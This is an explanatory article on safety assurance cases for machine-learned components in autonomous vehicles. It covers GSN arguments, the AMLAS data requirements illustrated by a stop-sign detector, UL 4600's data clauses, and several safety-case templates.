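# Data requirements and dataset coverage arguments in machine learning assurance cases

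## Assurance cases and why data stand in for a specification

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is acceptable safety, engineers call it a safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that standards and regulations require safety cases in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control. Developers of self-driving cars now write them too. Much of what a self-driving car does depends on machine learning. Developers collect examples and fit a model to them instead of writing rules for, say, recognising a pedestrian. The safety case then needs an argument that the examples are good enough, and engineers have far less practice making that argument than arguing about ordinary software.

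### Claims, argument and evidence

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an argument as a connected series of claims that together aim to establish an overall claim. Broad claims rest on narrower ones, and the narrowest rest on evidence such as a test report or an analysis. Many engineers draw this structure in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. A rectangle holds a claim, called a "goal". A parallelogram holds a "strategy", which briefly explains why the narrower claims together support the broader one. A circle, called a "solution", refers to a piece of evidence. Lines with solid arrowheads link a claim to its support, and lines with hollow arrowheads link it to its context and assumptions. An oval marked with the letter A holds an assumption, which is a statement that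 the argument deliberately leaves unproved.

A small example, built mostly from the standard's own illustrations, has a rectangle at the top with the claim "System X is acceptably safe". A parallelogram below it describes the argument, which appeals to the elimination of all hazards. A context box beside the parallelogram refers to the list of identified hazards, and an oval contains the assumption that this list includes every credible hazard. Further down, each hazard has its own rectangle with the claim that the designers have eliminated it. A circle under the rectangle for hazard H1 refers to a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an unwanted event to the component failures that could cause it.

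If a reviewer thinks of a hazard that is missing from the list, the top claim no longer follows, even though every fault tree is still correct and every lower claim still holds. The reviewer can point to the oval that failed, and most of the notation's value is in making this possible. The club states explicitly that drawing an argument in GSN does nothing to make it true.

The context boxes matter because a safety claim holds only in the setting it names. For an autonomous system, the most important context is the operating domain, the conditions in which its makers intend it to work. In driving, the usual term is operational design domain (ODD). The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a car that drives itself only on freeways, by day and in good weather. A safety case for that car offers no assurance about driving on a country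 lane at night. It also depends on the car detecting when fog comes in. If the car uses a camera and a learned classifier to do this, their errors create an additional safety problem.

### From hazard to tested code

Safety engineers follow an established process for conventional software. They identify hazards, estimate how likely and how harmful each one is, choose measures against it, and write safety requirements. Then they build the system and check whether it meets its specification (verification) and serves its purpose (validation). They split the requirements for the whole system into more specific ones for its parts, until a programmer has something precise enough to code from, and later test each level against the requirements written for it. This process is called the V-model because diagrams show the splitting as a downward slope and the testing as an upward one.

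For a boiler that could burst, a requirement might be that a relief valve shall open when the pressure exceeds 8 bar. A programmer writes a line that compares the sensor reading with 8 and records the requirement's number next to it. A tester, working from the requirement and not the code, writes one test at 9 bar and one at 5. An assessor can then follow the links from the hazard to the line of code and its tests, or from the line back to the hazard, which engineers call traceability.

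Structural code coverage is a check on that chain. It measures how much of the code the tests actually ran: the share of statements, for instance, or whether each decision came out both true and false. In NASA's *SWE-189*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, the suggested figure for its two highest classes of software is 100% on both counts. Suppose the two boiler tests leave one branch unrun, a branch that holds the valve shut while a maintenance switch is on. NASA gives four possible explanations for such a gap:

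- a requirement is missing, and the code does something essential that nobody wrote down;
- a test is missing for a requirement that does exist;
- the code is dead, and serves no requirement at all;
- the code is deactivated, and runs only in some other configuration.

Each of them requires the project manager to act. Once the team has closed or explained every gap, it has good grounds for saying that all the code has been exercised and traces to a requirement. A report published by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, therefore treats coverage both as a measure of how complete the requirements-based tests are and as support for the claim that the software contains no unintended function. According to *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015), coverage analysis under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, either shows that the tests are adequate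 or leads to their refinement.

None of this proves that the software is correct. Tests at 9 and 5 bar run both branches of the valve code, but they would miss a typing error that set the threshold to 8.5 instead of 8. Nor can any coverage figure show that 8 bar was the right limit. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, complains that most assurance techniques deal with code specifications and neglect the link between a specification and the need behind it. She retells an old case of Nancy Leveson's, in which a computer controlling a chemical reactor was required to leave all controlled variables unchanged if a fault occurred. The system engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought they meant the valve setting. When a fault occurred just after the computer had opened the catalyst valve, the software left the valve open and the reactor overheated.

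Still, the mistake was in a written sentence, so anybody on the project could have asked what "controlled variables" meant and changed the wording before the plant ran. A learned component often has no such sentence.

### Fitting a function to examples

The kind of machine learning that matters most here is supervised learning. It starts from a training set of $n$ pairs,

$$T = (x_1, y_1), (x_2, y_2), \ldots, (x_n, y_n),$$

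where each $x_i$ is an input and each $y_i$ is the label that goes with it. For a road-sign classifier, $x_i$ is the list of pixel values in an image, over six million numbers for a single high-definition frame (developers usually shrink or crop it first), and $y_i$ is "stop" or "give way", typically assigned by a person. Paterson and colleagues assume that an unknown function $f$ produced the labels, so that $y = f(x)$. The aim is to find a function $h$ that approximates $f$.

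The function $h$ has adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$, and a large neural network has millions of them. Training searches for parameters that make the average loss small:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(h_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $L$ is a penalty that grows as the output of $h$ departs from the label. The sum runs over the $n$ examples and over nothing else. Two settings of the parameters can have the same loss on $T$ and still disagree about a sign that $T$ does not contain, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either of them. What developers want is generalisation, meaning good performance on inputs outside $T$. They pursue it through the design of the model, the training technique and the choice of examples.

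### Where the chain breaks

The upper links of the conventional chain still apply to machine learning. Paterson and colleagues use the example of a car that must obey stop signs. The hazard is that the car misses a sign and collides at the junction. Analysts ask how many misses per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver, and how many stop signs the car will meet over that distance. They also account for the camera's frame rate, the car's speed and its worst-case braking. The resulting safety requirement is that the component shall correctly detect a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. Two more requirements limit false detections to under 1% per frame and position errors to 1.2 metres.

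The next step is to restate these as an ML safety requirement, which can be measured on a model. Paterson and colleagues choose a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Mean average precision is a score between 0 and 1 that combines missed signs, false detections and how well the box the model draws fits each sign. A model can miss more signs and keep the same score by making fewer false detections, so the team has to show that a model that reaches 0.90 meets all three of the original requirements. A further requirement is that the model reach the same score across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

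In a conventional project, somebody would now specify what a stop sign is, including its shape, its colour and how much of it ivy may cover before it no longer counts. Here nobody writes that specification. According to the National Academies, a learned component's specification is its set of training examples, and Paterson and colleagues likewise treat data as an encoding of the component's specification. The figure of 0.90 sets how well the model must perform against the correct answers defined by the labelled images.

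Requirements cannot be traced to individual parts of a trained network. The network is a large array of numbers, and any one of them may play some part in recognising many different signs. If the customer withdrew the stop-sign requirement, no engineer could find the lines to delete. Code coverage can still be measured, but the result is uninformative. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested 15 networks and found that for most of the systems a single randomly picked input was enough to reach 100% code coverage. This is to be expected, since nearly every input passes through the same program of multiplications and additions. A good network differs from a bad one in its numbers, not its program, so a missing requirement does not show up as unexecuted code.

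A formula from requirements engineering helps to show what has moved. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) takes it from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson:

$$D, S \models R.$$

If the assumptions $D$ about the world hold and the machine meets its specification $S$, then the requirements $R$ follow. For the boiler, $S$ is the 8-bar rule, and $D$ includes the assumptions that the sensor is accurate and that the valve vents fast enough. For the sign detector, the labelled images contain most of $S$ and much of $D$, especially the assumption that signs on the road will look like those in the images. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that assumptions about the setting often stay implicit in the selection of training data. For example, a team that collects all its images in summer assumes, perhaps without intending to, that the detector will not encounter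 snow.

A specification made of examples is also bound to be incomplete. The boiler rule covers every pressure, including untested ones, whereas a set of images covers only the images it contains. For any other input, the National Academies note, safety depends on a kind of smoothness, meaning that an input between known examples should get a response between theirs. Some learning algorithms make that hard to achieve. This is part of a wider difficulty that Habli, Lawton and colleagues call the semantic gap, in which the normal conditions for completely specifying intended behaviour are absent for autonomous systems.

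Specialists disagree about how well traditional safety engineering methods apply to machine learning. Shaw cites the safety engineer Philip Koopman's view that machine learning, being probabilistic and not rigorous, breaks the V-model. Shahbeigi and Hawkins, in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, say only that traditional approaches to safety requirements may not apply well. The National Academies keep the V-model but change the work done on each side of it. On the descending side, designers specify the amount and properties of the training data for each learned component.

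Probability alone seems a weak reason to give up the V-model, since the 95% in the stop-sign requirement is already a rate and came from fairly ordinary safety analysis. The loss of a human-readable specification is a stronger reason, because assessors compared both the code and the tests against it. The obvious replacement is data requirements, the conditions a dataset must meet so that a model built or tested on it can satisfy the ML safety requirements. But the National Academies list the need for better tools for writing data requirements as a research gap.

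### The two jobs of data

Developers use data both to train a model and as evidence about it. For every case that worries the analysts, Rob Ashmore, a fellow of the British defence laboratory Dstl, asks how the training data represent it and how the verification activities address it. The answers can differ because a dataset may be suitable for training but not for verification, or the reverse.

A model that stores every training image with its label and answers "no sign" to any other image would score perfectly on the training data, but a vehicle relying on it would drive through every stop sign on the road. Performance on the training data is therefore no evidence of performance in service, however rich those data are.

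Data suited to verification can also be unsuited to training. Paterson and colleagues want verification data to be accurate and relevant to the operating domain, but not necessarily balanced across classes or complete in the conditions they include. They want the data to over-represent hard cases that could realistically occur, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light, and they ask the people who gather the data to do so with an "adversarial mindset". This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the resulting data would be poor for training because they would include too few plain signs in daylight. They are also limited as evidence, because the failure rate on deliberately hard images is not an estimate of the failure rate on an ordinary drive.

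The three datasets in AMLAS reflect this division of labour. AMLAS is a six-stage method for building the safety case of a machine-learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues first published it at York in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021).

| Dataset | Who uses it | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Development data | The developers | To build the model |
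| Internal test data | The developers | To choose among candidate models |
| Verification data | Verifiers independent of the developers | For the final check, once the developers consider a model fit for release |

Development data usually include what machine learning practitioners call a validation set, which they use for tuning. This is unrelated to what safety engineers mean by validation.

Internal test data should be separate from verification data, even though the model was fitted to neither, because choosing the model with the best internal test score biases that score upward. Suppose a team tests 20 candidate models, each with a true detection rate of 95%, on the same 1,000 images of signs. Chance gives each model's score a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score around 96.3% on average, and the team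 will pick that model. Its expected score on fresh data is still 95%.

Independence therefore has to cover people as well as data. The National Academies want a separate verification team that writes its own data requirements and collects its own data. They also suggest that several teams draw up requirements independently, and take good agreement among the teams as a sign that the requirements are valid. Agreement is some evidence of validity, but teams with the same training may well overlook the same conditions.

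Verification data can also lose their independence from development data when everyone follows the rules. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so randomly splitting one recording can put near copies of the development images into the verification set. If a model fails its final check and the verifiers return the images it got wrong for retraining, those images become development data, and the next check needs new ones.

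## The claim that the data are sufficient: AMLAS and its four properties

A team with three separate datasets must still argue that the images in them are good enough. Under AMLAS, the team supports this claim by showing that the data have four properties. Relevance means the data come from the environment and equipment in which the component will work, or from sufficiently similar ones. Completeness means the data include every condition listed as important in the operating domain. Balance means each class has enough samples for the model to meet the safety requirements. Accuracy means the measurements and labels reflect the world closely enough for those requirements; it does not refer to the model's accuracy score. Engineers have used the method on real components, including a wildfire detector and an emergency braking system, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance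 of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*.

### How the definitions moved

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) drew the four properties from a survey of about two decades of research. Its example of irrelevant data is a set of German road signs for a car meant to drive in the UK. It also includes under relevance some problems that the later definitions leave out, such as a patient identifier whose values reveal which patients already have a diagnosis.

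Completeness was originally a demanding property, concerning how the samples were spread across the possible inputs and whether suitable distributions and combinations of features were present. A set of animal photographs would fail if background correlated too closely with species. If nearly every wolf stands on snow, a model can score well by recognising snow. Ashmore and colleagues also asked whether the data covered inputs an attacker might supply and inputs caused by faults elsewhere in the system. A cracked camera lens counts as such a fault, but a fly on the lens is part of normal operation.

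A year later, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, illustrated completeness more simply, with a requirement that the training set contain scans from all four models of MRI machine in use in UK hospitals. In the 2021 AMLAS guidance, Hawkins and colleagues have a similar requirement about X-ray machines but classify it as relevance. Completeness requires every model in use to appear in the data, whereas relevance requires every image to come from a machine in use or from something that behaves like one. A training set with scans from only one of the four MRI models would therefore be entirely relevant but far from complete.

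The 2021 guidance also tied completeness to a list by having the team check the data against the dimensions of variation named in the ML safety requirements or in the description of the operating context. In the 2025 journal paper, Paterson and colleagues define completeness as the extent to which all the identified features of concern are present in the samples for all classes. A list is much easier to audit than a distribution, but it can miss a severe imbalance. Suppose 999 of 1,000 wolves stand on snow and one stands on grass. Both backgrounds are present for wolves, so the dataset satisfies a literal reading of the 2025 definition, although it has the fault that the 2019 definition was meant to catch.

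The definition of balance changed in two ways. In 2019 it covered the distribution of any feature in the dataset, mainly the number of samples per class. Ashmore and colleagues gave the example of a model for people of all ages built with data from volunteers who are nearly all between 20 and 40. The 2021 guidance kept this broad definition, and Hawkins and colleagues treat the training data for a DeepMind model that predicts acute kidney failure as unbalanced because 93.6% of the patients were male. By 2025 balance "typically" concerned only the number of samples in each class, and other features had moved to completeness. The standard for balance also changed, from an even distribution to a number of samples sufficient for the ML safety requirements.

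The new standard is an improvement, since safety does not depend on equal numbers as such. Moving the other features out is harder to defend. In the kidney example, the classes are presumably patients who develop the condition and patients who do not, and both may be plentiful. Women are also present, at 6.4%. The data could therefore pass on both balance and completeness, and a team would catch the problem only by writing a specific requirement about women, which the definitions do not oblige it to do.

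### Four activities and the documents they produce

Data management is the third of the six AMLAS stages. It starts from the ML safety requirements and consists of activities 6 to 9.

In activity 6 the team writes the data requirements, giving each property at least some consideration, and states its assumptions about the operating environment. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, every image must come from a camera position like the one on the vehicle, which excludes aerial views of the road. The team also writes a data requirements justification report, which explains why these requirements are enough.

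Activity 7 produces the development, internal test and verification data, along with a data generation log. Developers collect the data, preprocess it (such as by adding labels or filling in missing values) and augment it with samples derived from existing ones or taken from a simulator. Many datasets could meet the same requirements, so the log records the decisions that led to this one. For instance, if many records in a heart-disease dataset lack a blood pressure reading, the developers may estimate it from the patient's age, which a reviewer would struggle to discover from the finished data.

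In activity 8, the team checks the data against the requirements and records the validation results. If the data fall short, AMLAS requires a justification. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a young child crossing in front of a fast car, which matters for safety but which nobody can reasonably collect data on. The provision is sensible, but it also allows a dataset to miss one of its own requirements and remain in the safety case as long as somebody accepts the reason. An assessor therefore has to read the justifications as well as the list of requirements marked as met.

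In Activity 9, the team turns this into an argument by filling in a pattern that AMLAS supplies. The pattern is a GSN diagram with blanks in curly brackets for the team's own requirements, datasets and results.

### The two premises

The top claim of the pattern is that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient. Two claims support it:

1. The data requirements are sufficient to ensure that it is possible to develop a model that satisfies the ML safety requirements.
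2. The data satisfy the data requirements.

A year before the guidance, Picardi and colleagues published a pattern for arguing only that the team's activities had achieved each property. Adding the first premise to the diagram was an advance because it shows a step that readers could otherwise miss.

Most of the evidence supports the second premise, which splits into four narrower claims, one for each property. Each claim refers to the validation results. Much of this is ordinary checking, such as counting the images in each class, tabulating the weather in each image, and having a second person inspect a random sample of labels. For satellite images of bush fires, Hawkins and colleagues suggest having at least three people agree on each label.

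The only evidence for the first premise is the justification report. In that report, Paterson and colleagues write, the team explains "why it is believed that the specified requirements are sufficient". Producing it may take expert review and statistical analysis, but AMLAS sets no test that the report must pass. The origin of the four properties does not show that the requirements are sufficient either, since the properties came from a survey of research and not from an analysis of accidents. Paterson and colleagues list how to justify the properties from a safety perspective as an open question.

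Statistical analysis can help with part of this. A team could train one model with images of heavy rain and another without them, then compare how well the two detect signs in heavy rain. That would show whether a listed condition matters, but not whether an unlisted one does, because nobody would have tagged the images for it. Whether the list is long enough remains mainly a matter of expert judgement. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) repeats the same four properties and calls for data management that recognises the limitations of every dataset collected at design time.

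Hawkins and colleagues deliberately made the first premise a weak claim by using the word "possible", because data alone cannot guarantee that a model will meet its requirements. A team that trains a model and shows that it meets them has also shown that this was possible, with or without a report. That demonstration is only as good as the data used for testing, so the premise matters most for the verification data. But the premise is worded in terms of developing a model, which hardly fits those data. AMLAS covers this gap in its fifth stage with a separate claim, supported by another written justification, that the test data are sufficient to verify the intent of each ML safety requirement in the operating context.

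### The stop-sign requirements in full

Paterson and colleagues apply the method to the stop-sign detector, which has three safety requirements: detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres (SR1), false detections below 1% per frame (SR2) and position within 1.2 metres (SR3). They replace these with two ML safety requirements. MLR1 is the minimum mean average precision of 0.90, and MLR2 requires the same score across four levels each of rain, fog and glare angle, and three levels each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

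The step from SR3 to MLR1 is weaker than it looks. Mean average precision uses intersection over union, the area that the predicted box shares with the labelled box divided by the total area the two cover, so it does not measure position in metres. Paterson and colleagues propose to calculate distances from the development images and show that an overlap poor enough to violate MLR1 also violates SR3. The safety case needs the converse, that any model which violates SR3 also violates MLR1. Otherwise a model could satisfy MLR1 and still put signs in the wrong place.

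The converse is probably false if "position" includes distance along the road. A sign at 78.8 metres looks only about 1.5% larger than the same sign at 80 metres. Correctly centred boxes drawn for the two distances would have an intersection over union of about 0.97, so the detector could be wrong by the full 1.2 metres with hardly any effect on its score.

The data requirements come next. The last column shows how Paterson and colleagues suggest that a team might declare each one met.

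| | Property | Requirement | Grounds for declaring it met |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR1 | Relevance | Images are sufficiently representative of those from the vehicle's camera | A different camera took them, but its performance characteristics are comparable and the resolution is identical |
| DR2 | Relevance | All road signs in the images are signs found on UK roads | The images come from Germany, so the team removes those with signs that do not apply in the UK |
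| DR3 | Accuracy | Each bounding box contains the whole stop sign, even if something obscures part of it | Labellers had training, and the team checked a random sample of boxes |
| DR4 | Balance | Every sign in the Highway Code has an equal number of samples | The team merged the rare wildlife signs into one class and discarded surplus speed signs |
| DR5 | Completeness | Samples represent each viable combination of the features in MLR2 | Too few images showed heavy rain, so the team added synthetic ones |

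These answers are illustrations, so it would be unfair to judge them as a finished safety case. But people learn a method from its worked example, and every row here is an answer to the second premise. Paterson and colleagues offer no sample text for the justification report.

The report would be hard to write because none of the five requirements sets a minimum number of images. One image for each combination of conditions, 1,728 at most, would satisfy DR5. If the Highway Code had 144 kinds of sign and the images were divided equally among them, 12 would show a stop sign. That dataset could meet DR1 to DR5, but few engineers would expect a detector trained on it to reach 0.90 in every listed condition. Meeting all the requirements as written therefore does not establish the first premise.

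### Where the answers are weak

The answer to DR1 is weak because resolution is only the number of pixels. Two cameras can both produce images 1,920 pixels wide while one has a 60-degree field of view and the other a 90-degree one. A sign 75 centimetres across, seen from 80 metres, covers about 16 pixels in the first camera's images and 9 in the second's. Training images from the first camera would contain few signs that small at the distance where SR1 begins to apply. Colour response, noise and behaviour in low sun can differ too. The phrase "performance characteristics" may be meant to include all this. If so, the argument should name the characteristics and give the figures. Under the 2021 guidance, a team may use data from a similar system if it states the compromise and justifies it in the data generation log. The most direct justification would be to mount both cameras on one vehicle,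 drive it past signs, and compare the detection rates.

For DR2, the team takes the data that Ashmore and colleagues had used as their example of irrelevant data and tries to repair them by deletion. This satisfies the requirement as written, because DR2 covers only the signs. The rest of each image still shows a German road, where traffic keeps to the right and most signs stand on that side. SR2 depends heavily on the rest of the image, since things like trees and advertising boards cause false detections. Hawkins and colleagues had asked for more in 2021, when they wrote that images for a pedestrian detector meant for European roads should include the types of road furniture found in the countries of deployment.

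Deleting images also does not add the missing ones. British give-way signs carry the words "GIVE WAY", while German ones are blank triangles. If the team removes the German version, it still has no examples of the British one, and DR4 then fails as well because that sign has no samples. The gap matters because Paterson and colleagues name mistaking a stop sign for a give-way sign as one of the errors that could be unsafe.

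DR3 has a smaller defect that directly affects the score. It requires the box to contain the whole sign but doesn't limit the size of the box. If the labellers drew boxes 20% too wide and 20% too tall, a detector that outlined every sign perfectly would get an intersection over union of only 0.69, because its box would cover 1/1.44 of the labelled one. In the 2021 guidance, an example requirement for a pedestrian detector allows its boxes to be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that fits, and a similar limit on labels would solve the problem. The evidence for DR3 also refers to training in labelling partially obscured *vehicles*, not stop signs. This is presumably a slip, but an assessor should catch it, because it leaves the requirement without the evidence it needs.

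For DR4, the team has changed the classes instead of the data. The requirement was an equal number of samples for each sign in the Highway Code, and several of those signs now share a class. This hardly matters for stop signs, since SR1 to SR3 do not depend on telling one animal sign from another. But the vehicle might need to slow down more for deer than for ducks. Whether one class is enough depends on how the vehicle needs to respond, so the team should go back to the safety requirements to decide.

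A merged class can also hide the shortage that prompted the merger. If 900 of its 1,000 images show deer signs, a model can recognise every deer sign, miss all the other wildlife signs and still score 90% on the class. Ashmore and colleagues noted a related problem, small isolated regions of the input that contain a single class, and listed finding them as an open challenge. It would have been more candid to keep the classes separate and report the imbalance. Hawkins and colleagues allow this where a class is naturally rare, provided the team also justifies using the data. The 2025 definition of balance requires only enough samples, so DR4 was stricter than necessary in requiring equal numbers.

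Synthetic rain is the answer that most needs further evidence. Besides streaking the image, real heavy rain puts drops on the lens, throws up spray, darkens the sky and makes the road reflect headlights. Ashmore and colleagues listed it as an open challenge to show that synthetic data suit the real operating domain rather than some peculiarity of the simulation. The 2021 guidance requires the team to identify the gaps between the simulation and the real world and show that they are not material to building a safe system. The example mentions only that the team added the samples.

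The risk is greater if the same software also generates the rain in the verification data, which AMLAS permits where real images are unobtainable. The model may learn how the software draws rain, and the verifiers would then test it on rain drawn the same way. High scores on both sets would be weak evidence of how well the model performs in real rain. A team with only a few real images of heavy rain would probably do best to save them for verification and check whether the model detects signs in them about as often as in the synthetic ones.

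### Why verification data are exempt from two of the properties

Paterson and colleagues exempt verification data from the balance and completeness requirements because these data are meant to reveal realistic ways the model can fail. Hawkins and colleagues describe the aim as testing models "to breaking point", and data that reflect normal driving would contain few scenes hard enough for that.

The exemption makes good sense for balance. Training minimises an average loss, so if stop signs make up 1% of the examples, a model can perform poorly on them and still have a low average loss. Testing does not change the model, and verifiers can report a separate score for each sign, so it does no harm if one sign has ten times as many images as another, provided the rarer one has enough for its score to be meaningful.

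Completeness is more difficult. Paterson and colleagues reasonably observe that complete coverage is unlikely to be possible for most real systems, and they recommend other forms of verification to compensate. In their example, verifiers add increasing amounts of artificial fog to the images until the model's score drops below 0.90, at a fog level of 0.5. If the fog in operation is never thicker than that, the team may argue that the detector is robust to fog. However, the fog is again synthetic, and someone still has to establish how thick a level of 0.5 would be on a real road.

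MLR2 covers the full range of every listed feature, so if a condition is missing from the verification data, the requirement has not been tested under that condition. The earlier York guidance reflects this. *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data*, by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, applies the same four properties to verification data as to training data. Hawkins and colleagues ask for verification evidence that clearly shows coverage of the dimensions of variability and their combinations.

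The argument pattern does not reflect the exemption either. Its top claim covers all three datasets, and the 2021 guidance states that all three must satisfy the data requirements, including those for balance and completeness. A team that followed the 2025 paper exactly would have to argue that its verification data meet DR4 and DR5 while maintaining that they need not. The simplest repair is to write separate requirements for the verification data. These could omit DR4, require enough images in each listed condition for a meaningful score, and specify the difficult combinations that the verifiers must seek out.

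## What UL 4600 asks a safety case to say about data

Under AMLAS, a condition that nobody on the team thought of will be missing from both the data requirements and the report that justifies them. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, partly protects against this by listing many topics that a safety case must address.

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American standards organisation, published the first edition of UL 4600 in 2020. The standard covers vehicles that drive without human supervision and anything else their safety depends on, such as maintenance or a route planner in the cloud. Developers follow it voluntarily. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicles*, the United States has no mandatory federal regulations specifically for these vehicles.

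### Topics to address, and no pass mark

UL 4600 consists largely of claims that the safety case must support, along with prompts listing what the team has to consider and warnings about known pitfalls. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that each prompt is mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. UL's *Intent and key principles* describes the standard as technology-neutral, with no pass/fail criteria or set level of acceptable risk. The standard therefore does not specify a minimum number of heavy rain images, for example, and the developer has to propose a number and argue for it.

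In the scope statement of the third edition, UL (2023) allows a team to exclude a difficult condition from the operational design domain, but the team must argue that the exclusion does not itself create an unacceptable risk. A team that excludes snow must still deal with snow that was not forecast. In UL's example, the team argues in the safety case that the vehicle can stop in its lane despite the snow, and that snow is rare enough at the deployment location for these stops to be an acceptable risk.

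Even if a team excludes snow from the operating domain, the car has to notice snow, then keep track of its lane and the surrounding traffic until it has stopped. The team therefore needs snowy images, at least to test those functions. It also needs local weather records to support the claim that snow is rare. Under AMLAS, a team that left snow out of the operating domain could easily leave it out of the data requirements too.

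### The clauses on data

The scope statement includes "the effects of potentially inaccurate, incorrect, incomplete, or biased data" and applies this to training data, test data, other validation data and field reports. These adjectives correspond roughly to the AMLAS criteria of accuracy, completeness and balance. None matches AMLAS's relevance criterion as directly, although images of German roads used for a British car could perhaps count as biased.

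Field reports have no counterpart among the three AMLAS datasets, and they can have their own bias. If staff file a report only when they notice a near miss, a training set built from those reports will contain few of the errors that nobody notices.

The word "effects" means the team must trace a flaw in the data to its consequences. If labellers missed 2% of the pedestrians in the training images, the safety case should consider how much more often the detector will overlook pedestrians and what the car will do when that happens. UL 4600 also puts inaccurate simulation models and defective data-processing tools in scope. These would include synthetic rain that looks unlike real rain and a script that silently discards images taken at night.

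Sections 8.3 to 8.5 of the voting version, the draft that UL (2019) released in December 2019, contain more detailed claims about sensing, perception and machine learning. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, found that these sections specify claims that the manufacturer must support with arguments and evidence, but do not prescribe how to test perception. For instance, clause 8.4.1 contains the claim that perception performs acceptably. The evidence must include at least the false negative rate (how often the system misses real objects) and the false positive rate (how often it reports objects that are not there).

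Under this clause, the stop-sign detector's team would have to report the rate of each kind of error as well as mean average precision, which merges the two. Each rate still depends on the mix of images in the test set. Suppose the detector misses 1% of signs in clear weather and 20% in heavy rain. Its false negative rate is 1.95% on a test set with 5% rainy images and 4.8% on one with 20%. The team could meet the reporting requirement with either test set, so the safety case needs a separate argument about which mixture is right.

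The voting version is nearly identical to the first edition, but the second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the sensor requirements in section 8. Some of the wording that Hoss and colleagues reviewed may therefore be out of date. The third edition, from March 2023, extended the standard to autonomous trucks. ANSI, the American standards institute, still listed it as the most recent edition in June 2026.

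### Three argument templates and where they stop

UL 4600 does not prescribe a structure for the safety argument, so developers have turned to templates. Three of the best-known templates for autonomous systems leave the data claim undeveloped, each at a different point.

Wagner and Carlan (2024) wrote *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* specifically for UL 4600. They work at Edge Case Research, the company that drew up the standard with UL. The framework's top claim is that the "autonomous driver" is safe enough to operate in its operational design domain. Of the three pillars supporting this claim, "Live It Right" covers the organisation and its safety culture, "Engineer It Right" covers hazard analysis, design and testing, and "Operate It Right" covers what happens on the road. Under "Engineer It Right", analysts draw a fault tree for each hazard and estimate how often each cause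 will occur.

The framework focuses on processes, and Wagner and Carlan's description of the pillars includes no separate argument that the training data are adequate. They suggest using the AMLAS patterns to refine their claims about learned components. Leaving that detail to AMLAS is reasonable, but it makes the safety case depend on AMLAS's weak first premise.

A different gap concerned Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*. Safety cases for whole vehicles are about crashes, while those for learned components are about scores on images, and earlier work gave little detail on how to get from one to the other. Their template starts with an upper limit on the probability of a crash caused by misperception. It divides this limit among hazardous scenarios, such as turning left across oncoming traffic where vehicles drive on the right. For each scenario, the probability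 is a product of three factors:

- how often the scenario arises;
- how often the component then makes a dangerous sequence of errors;
- how often such a sequence ends in a crash.

The second factor depends on conditions such as rain and light, so the template splits it further. For conditions $c_1, c_2, \ldots$ that do not overlap and together cover every case,

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{turn}) = \sum_j P(\text{error} \mid \text{turn}, c_j)\, P(c_j \mid \text{turn}).$$

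Suppose 5% of left turns take place in heavy rain, and the detector makes a dangerous error in 2% of those and 0.1% of the rest. The overall dangerous error rate for left turns is then 0.195%, and slightly more than half of it comes from turns in heavy rain. The team's few rainy left turns therefore deserve as much attention as all the others combined. The AMLAS data requirements for the stop-sign detector include no such weighting and specify only that each combination of conditions be present.

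In the last step, the template relates sequences of errors to errors in single frames, which testers can count. If a share $m$ of $N$ test frames contains the error, Salay and colleagues take as the upper limit

$$m + z\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{N}},$$

with $z = 2.58$ for 99% confidence. Ten errors in 1,000 frames give a limit of about 1.8%. The added margin allows only for chance. If the team meant to test heavy rain but all 1,000 frames show drizzle, the formula still gives 1.8%.

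Salay and colleagues state that the calculation assumes a representative sample, one in which conditions occur about as often as they will in operation. They leave the argument for that assumption to a separate module about the component, which their paper does not cover in detail. The assumption is stronger than relevance in AMLAS, and it conflicts with the advice to fill verification data with unusually hard cases. A team following both methods will probably need two test sets.

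Of the three, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) at Adelard, a British safety consultancy, treat data most fully. They wrote their templates for Dstl, with British regulation in mind. To judge whether data are adequate, they ask whether the dataset is large and diverse enough, whether anyone has validated it and whether it contains the right features. They then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, evidence or an inference. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a film of the detector repeatedly missing stop signs. An undercutting defeater only removes support for the claim. For example, if the verification images turn out to come from the wrong country, the detector may still be good enough, but the test no longer supports that claim.

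Several of their defeaters concern data, and they suggest possible responses to each:

| Reason for doubt | Suggested responses |
|---|---|
| There are too few data | Calculate early how many the safety targets require; extend the trials |
| The data are not diverse enough | Augment them |
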